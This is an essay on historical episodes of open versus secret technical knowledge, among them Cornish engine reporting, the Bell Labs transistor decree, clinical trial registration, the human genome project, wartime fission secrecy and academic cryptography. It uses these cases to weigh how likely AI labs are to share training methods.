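Mines in Cornwall, in south-west England, flooded constantly, and coal for their pumping engines had to come by sea from Wales. The steam engine that James Watt patented in 1769 used much less coal than earlier engines. His firm, Boulton & Watt, charged mine owners a third of what they saved on fuel and used the patent to block local engineers who had designed improvements. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how some owners put up unlicensed engines and lost the resulting court case in 1799. After the patent expired in 1800, the owners enjoyed their lower costs and neglected their engines for about a decade before progress sped up.

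In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report on the engines, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which ran until 1904. It described each engine's main technical features, how the mine ran it and its "duty". Duty was measured as the pounds of water an engine could raise one foot per bushel of coal. Watt's mature design had reached 26 million. According to an 1844 treatise quoted by Nuvolari, many small changes since 1821 had raised the average duty from 28 million to over 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million.

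Nuvolari attributes much of this acceleration to information sharing, but other things changed too. Richard Trevithick introduced a high-pressure engine around when the reports began and let anyone copy it. The mines were also expanding, so engineers had many chances to try new designs. When mining declined after the 1850s, the average duty slowly fell, although the *Reporter* kept appearing. Published results seem to have helped most while companies were building new engines and could apply what they learned.

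No law required the mines to share, but engineers who didn't share lost customers. Nuvolari's *Open source software development* describes how Arthur Woolf, a leading engineer, tried to charge royalties on an engine he patented in 1804. Most mine owners waited to use it until the patent expired in 1818. When Woolf invented an important valve in 1823, he did not patent it. James Sims patented an engine in 1841, and most mines avoided it even though it came second in the *Reporter* for efficiency.

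Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4% (12 of 128) up to 1812 to 0.9% (9 of 1,007) between 1813 and 1852. Cornish engineers had never taken out many patents, and their share fell mainly because they did not join the national rise in patenting. At their earlier share, they would have taken out about 94 patents in the later period.

The economic historian Robert Allen had already described similar behaviour among ironworks in Cleveland, in north-east England, in his 1983 article *Collective Invention*. Between the 1850s and the 1870s, firms there told each other how they had built their furnaces and how well the furnaces performed. They gradually raised the height of new furnaces from about 50 feet to 80 and the temperature of the air blown into them from about 600°F to 1,400°F, which saved fuel.

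Allen identified three conditions that made this profitable, and Nuvolari found all of them in Cornwall. Nobody had a theory that could predict how a new design would perform, so other firms' results were valuable. Independent engineers designed the equipment and moved from one client to the next, so they wanted their successes to be widely known. The owners also profited when neighbouring firms improved. In Cleveland, they owned local iron ore, which became more valuable as the district's furnaces became cheaper to run. In Cornwall, investors often held shares in several mines.

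AI labs meet Allen's condition about uncertainty, since they can't fully predict what will work in a large training run. AI researchers want reputations as much as the engineers did, and this helped change Apple's policy in 2016, but their employers decide what they may publish. Labs mostly don't meet the condition about ownership, because a lab's shareholders profit from its lead over other labs. A chip maker such as Nvidia is more like a Cleveland ore owner, since it gains from progress at any lab. Another difference is that the Cornish mines used engines but didn't sell them, so a mine lost no customers when a neighbouring mine had a better engine.

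Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, explain why sharing can cost an inventor little and why it often stops. Suppose an old process costs $100 a tonne and a new one $60, leaving aside the cost of equipment. Firms with the new process can't yet supply the whole market, so the old producers still sell some of the output and their costs keep the price near $100. One of the firms using the new process then cuts its costs to $50. It earns about $50 a tonne whether or not it shares the improvement with its rivals, because the old producers' costs set the price. Once the new process has replaced the old one, competition pushes the price down to $60. The inventor now earns $10 a tonne if it keeps the improvement secret and nothing if it shares it. In Bessen and Nuvolari's model, a patent on the improvement becomes more than four times as valuable after the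 old process has gone.

American weaving fits this account well. Mechanics freely shared designs for power looms from 1817, while the looms still competed with hand weaving and British imports. By 1833 power looms had replaced both for coarse cloth. Manufacturers then largely stopped sharing designs, and inventors patented the significant inventions of the 1840s and 1850s. Cornish mines had about a tenth of the world market in the 1860s and were still competing with many less efficient mines overseas.

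A shortage of compute can put an AI lab in a similar position for a time. Moonshot had more customers than it could serve in July 2026, so it would have lost few sales if a rival had improved. But AI companies set their prices in response to each other more than to an older technology, as when Chinese companies cut prices after DeepSeek did in 2024. Bessen and Nuvolari's model would then predict secrecy, even though AI has replaced only some of the human work it competes with.

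### Bell Labs and the transistor

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. Anyone could read the patents, which came out in 1950 and 1951, but using the inventions required permission. In September 1951 Bell invited about 300 scientists and engineers to a symposium. PBS reports that they left with a good sense of what a transistor could do but little idea of how to build one. Companies had to pay $25,000 for a licence to learn how. The licensees sent staff to a second symposium in April 1952, where Bell taught them to manufacture transistors.

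The US government had sued in 1949 to break up AT&T, and the managers did not want to draw attention to the company's power by charging high prices. Some of Bell's engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements. The government had not ordered this disclosure, but its lawsuit made secrecy riskier for AT&T.

Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, measured the effect by counting how often other companies cited Bell's transistor patents in their own patents. They matched 72 of the Bell patents with patents from outside Bell that had the same year, technical field and number of citations before 1952. From 1953, Bell's patents gained extra citations equal to about 135% of the comparison group's average. Some of the research behind these citations might have happened later anyway.

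In January 1956 AT&T settled the lawsuit by accepting a consent decree, a court order agreed by both sides. It had to license 7,820 existing patents, most of them without royalties, to almost anyone who asked, and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used a similar comparison and found that other companies' citations to these patents rose by 17% over five years. The patents were already public, so the rise mainly reflects free permission to use known inventions. Royalties on the transistor patents also fell to zero in 1956, but citations to them rose no further. Companies could already license those patents for 2% of the selling price.

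The transistor was far more important than the average invention, so the gap between 135% and 17% does not measure the value of Bell's teaching. Nagler and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the training from that of the licence that came with it. Companies that had attended the symposia increased their citations most relative to their earlier patenting, but companies that had not attended accounted for most of the total increase. Both permission and know-how therefore seem to have mattered.

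The decree, which Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, reprinted in a book about the company, also covered unpublished know-how. AT&T had to give manufacturing drawings and specifications to any American licensee that asked for them. It could charge a reasonable fee and require the licensee to keep the information confidential, so the decree made AT&T share secrets with other manufacturers but not publish them. The Justice Department could inspect AT&T's records and interview its staff, and the court would settle disputes over fees.

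The decree did little for AT&T's direct competitors. About 42% of the patents were most likely to be useful in telephone and telegraph equipment, yet almost none of the extra innovation occurred there. AT&T's telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a newcomer could use the patents but had nobody to sell to. In other industries, the decree helped small newcomers most. Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations of the patents by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies. A published AI method might likewise be of little use to a company that can't get enough compute or reach customers.

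A government would find it harder to impose such a decree on an AI lab. Officials could list AT&T's inventions because the company had patented them, but nobody outside a lab has a list of its secret methods. AT&T also had little to lose, because it kept its telephone monopoly and the decree barred it from the industries where others would use its patents. Its shares gained about 11% relative to the market in early 1954, when it began discussing a settlement. A frontier lab would have to give its methods to its competitors.

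### Clinical trials

Drug companies used to choose which trials of their medicines to publish. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the medical literature with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for 74 trials of antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made the drug seem to work.

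Journal editors acted before legislators did. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents several leading journals, announced that its members would reject papers on any trial starting from July 2005 unless the sponsor had registered it publicly before enrolling patients. Deborah Zarin and colleagues found that the main register, the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, grew from 13,153 trials in May 2005 to 22,714 that October. The editors had no legal power, but drug companies needed papers in respected journals to convince doctors, and university researchers needed them for their careers.

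A register shows that a trial exists and what it is supposed to measure, so outsiders can notice if the results never appear. In 2007 Congress also required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completion. The FDA could fine sponsors that failed to do so up to $10,000 a day.

| Trials | Measure | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
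| Trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs | Registered | 64% | 100% |
| The same trials | Results posted | 10% | 100% |
| Covered trials that ended in 2008–2012 | Results posted within a year | No results database | 13% |
| Covered trials with results due in 2018–2019 | Results posted within a year | – | 41% |

Constance Zou and colleagues compiled the figures for newly approved drugs. The FDA was already examining those trials closely, and the sponsors wanted its approval. Monique Anderson and colleagues found far lower compliance among all the trials that the law probably covered. Only 38% had posted results by September 2013, even counting late reports. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues produced the 41% figure after a 2016 regulation clarified the duty to report, and 64% of the trials in their sample eventually reported results. Anderson's and DeVito's teams identified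 the covered trials differently, which may explain part of the improvement.

By the time of DeVito's study, more than twelve years after the law passed, the FDA had not fined anyone. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021. Companies still reported more often than universities did, probably because they had staff for the paperwork and would need the FDA's approval again. The journals' rule worked faster than the law because editors enforced it on every paper they received.

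AI conferences could not copy the medical journals so easily, because a company can announce a model in a report on its own website and still reach its customers. Disclosing trial results also harms a company less than publishing a training method would. A rival can learn from the results whether a drug works, but a patent usually stops it from selling the drug. Trial results are closer to the test results that current AI laws require than to a training method. Registration could still be useful for AI safety tests, because if labs had to register a test before running it, outsiders would know which results were missing.

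### The human genome

In the early 1990s the American agencies that funded the Human Genome Project let researchers keep new data to themselves for up to six months. Leaders of the project met in Bermuda in February 1996 and agreed that laboratories would put any assembled human DNA sequence longer than 1,000 letters in a public database, preferably within 24 hours, and would not patent it. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had sequenced much of a worm's genome, had already worked this way and pressed for the rule.

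A few funders, mainly the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of the public sequencing. They could make daily release of the data a condition of their grants and check the database to see whether laboratories complied. Researchers gave up the chance to analyse their own data first, but a laboratory that refused would have lost its funding.

In 1998 Craig Venter and an equipment manufacturer founded Celera, which planned to sequence the genome within three years and sell access to the data. Celera could use everything the public project released under the rule and did not have to share its own data in return. The public funders spent more and brought their deadline forward in response, but kept the rule. Each side published a draft of the genome in February 2001. Academics could download limited amounts of Celera's data for free if they agreed not to redistribute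 it, while companies had to negotiate a licence.

In a 2013 paper, the economist Heidi Williams estimated the effect of these restrictions. In 2001, Celera held nearly 1,700 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. The public project released all of them by the end of 2003, so Celera's control of any gene lasted two years at most. Williams found 20–30% less later research and product development on these genes than on genes that had been public from the start. The gap was still visible at the end of the decade.

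Williams tested whether Celera's genes were simply less interesting to scientists, for example by following the same genes before and after they became public, and still found an effect. But her estimate concerns restricted access, because academics could see Celera's data on certain terms, so complete secrecy might have done more harm. Patents seem to have done less. Nagler and colleagues cite a later study by Bhaven Sampat and Williams that found patents on genes had no effect on later research. This may be because a patent application discloses the sequence to everyone.

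Public funders have much less influence over AI labs. The Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion over 13 years, less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in three months of 2026. The genome was also a single target that the public project could finish, whereas an AI lab can find new secrets after one becomes public. Once the public sequence was complete, Celera had little left to sell, and it gave up its database business in 2005.

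### Nuclear fission

Physicists in the 1930s published quickly and competed to be first. After German chemists reported in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, saw that this might make a bomb possible. That depended on whether each split released enough neutrons (particles that can split further atoms) to sustain a chain reaction. In early February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and suggested that physicists keep such results to themselves.

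Spencer Weart's 1976 article *Scientists with a Secret* reconstructs these events from the physicists' letters. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question in New York, disliked the idea of withholding results but went along with it. The New York teams sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editors to hold them. Joliot-Curie's team published its own evidence of extra neutrons in March. It rejected further appeals to withhold its work, partly because the subject was already in the press and it doubted that everyone would stay silent. The New York papers came out in April, along with a French estimate that each split nucleus released about 3.5 neutrons. Two groups of German scientists alerted their government that month.

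Szilard's plan failed because it needed every team's consent. Any team that withheld its results risked losing credit to one that published, and a single paper was enough to reveal the secret.

A second attempt to restrict publication on fission succeeded after war broke out. In June 1940 two Americans described a new element that forms from uranium, and British physicists protested that the paper could help Germany. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then organised a committee, and American journals sent it their papers on fission. If the committee advised against publication, the journal recorded the date on which it had received the paper and could print it after the war. Authors therefore kept their claim to have been first, which removed their main reason to publish against the committee's advice. The system was voluntary at first, but the government soon took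 over the research and imposed official secrecy.

The effect of withholding fission research is hard to measure. Fermi withheld his finding that very pure graphite could help to sustain a chain reaction. In 1941 a German team wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference publishing Fermi's finding would have made, because some German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled their team's measurement. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing work on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a bomb project.

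During World War II, the US government issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of view, but also reduced later invention based on it and led the affected companies to patent in other fields.

Hiding a training method gives an AI lab an advantage even if its rivals publish everything, so secrecy doesn't depend on a pact and should be more stable in AI than it was among physicists in peacetime. An agreement to withhold dangerous findings would face Szilard's problem, because any lab or university that found the same thing could publish it. Breit's practice of recording who found a result first might help, since it let researchers keep the credit without revealing the result.

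### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on codes and kept it secret. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could tap. The next year, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a practical system based on related ideas.

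The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, worried that published cryptography research would help foreign governments protect their messages. In July 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned the main engineering society that publishing such research might break the law on arms exports. Hellman and others still presented their work at a conference that autumn. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, one of them by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew both within months after protests.

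The NSA then asked for cooperation. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Researchers who submitted papers were free to ignore the agency's advice. The field held its first annual Crypto conference that year and founded an international association in 1982. The government had more success restricting encryption software than papers, through export rules that it relaxed only in 2000 after years of lawsuits and complaints from industry.

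Some secrets from this period later came out, and they show how long a method can stay secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, invented a system equivalent to RSA in 1973, about four years before the published version. IBM's researchers knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack codes, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it 16 years later, in 1990. Both cases are known because outsiders rediscovered the method. Secrets that nobody has rediscovered are missing from the record, so the typical secret may have lasted longer.

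The NSA faced cryptographers whose universities rewarded them for publishing and who needed little more than pencil, paper and a modest computer. It had no control over their jobs and little over their funding. Frontier AI researchers mostly work for companies that want secrecy themselves, and their most valuable experiments need compute that universities don't have. Open cryptography is a better guide to AI methods that outsiders can find with a few chips than to those that need large experiments. About half of the published innovations that Barnett examined were of the first kind. Labs will struggle to keep such methods secret for long if academics are working on the same problems.

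### Conditions behind each change

| Field | Change | What moved the norm | How people enforced it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornish engines | Mines published engine performance from 1811 | Investors gained from neighbours' progress, and engineers wanted a reputation | Mines avoided patented engines | Until 1904, though progress stalled when mining declined |
| Transistor and other Bell patents | AT&T licensed its inventions and taught others to use them | An antitrust lawsuit, and engineers' hope of learning from others | A court and the Justice Department, from 1956 | Free licences lasted until the patents expired |
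| Clinical trials | Sponsors registered trials from 2005 and posted results from 2008 | Evidence and scandals about hidden results | Journals rejected unregistered trials; the FDA rarely acted on missing results | Both duties remain, but many sponsors have posted results late or never |
| Human genome | Laboratories released data daily from 1996 | A few funders paid for most of the work | Conditions on grants, with compliance visible in a public database | Throughout the project, despite a private rival |
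| Nuclear fission | Physicists withheld papers from 1940 | War, after a peacetime attempt had failed | Journals consulted a committee, which let authors keep their priority | Until the end of the war, and longer for weapons research |
| Cryptography | Academics kept publishing despite pressure from 1977 | Universities rewarded papers, and research was cheap | The NSA could only ask for review of most papers | Open research has continued ever since |
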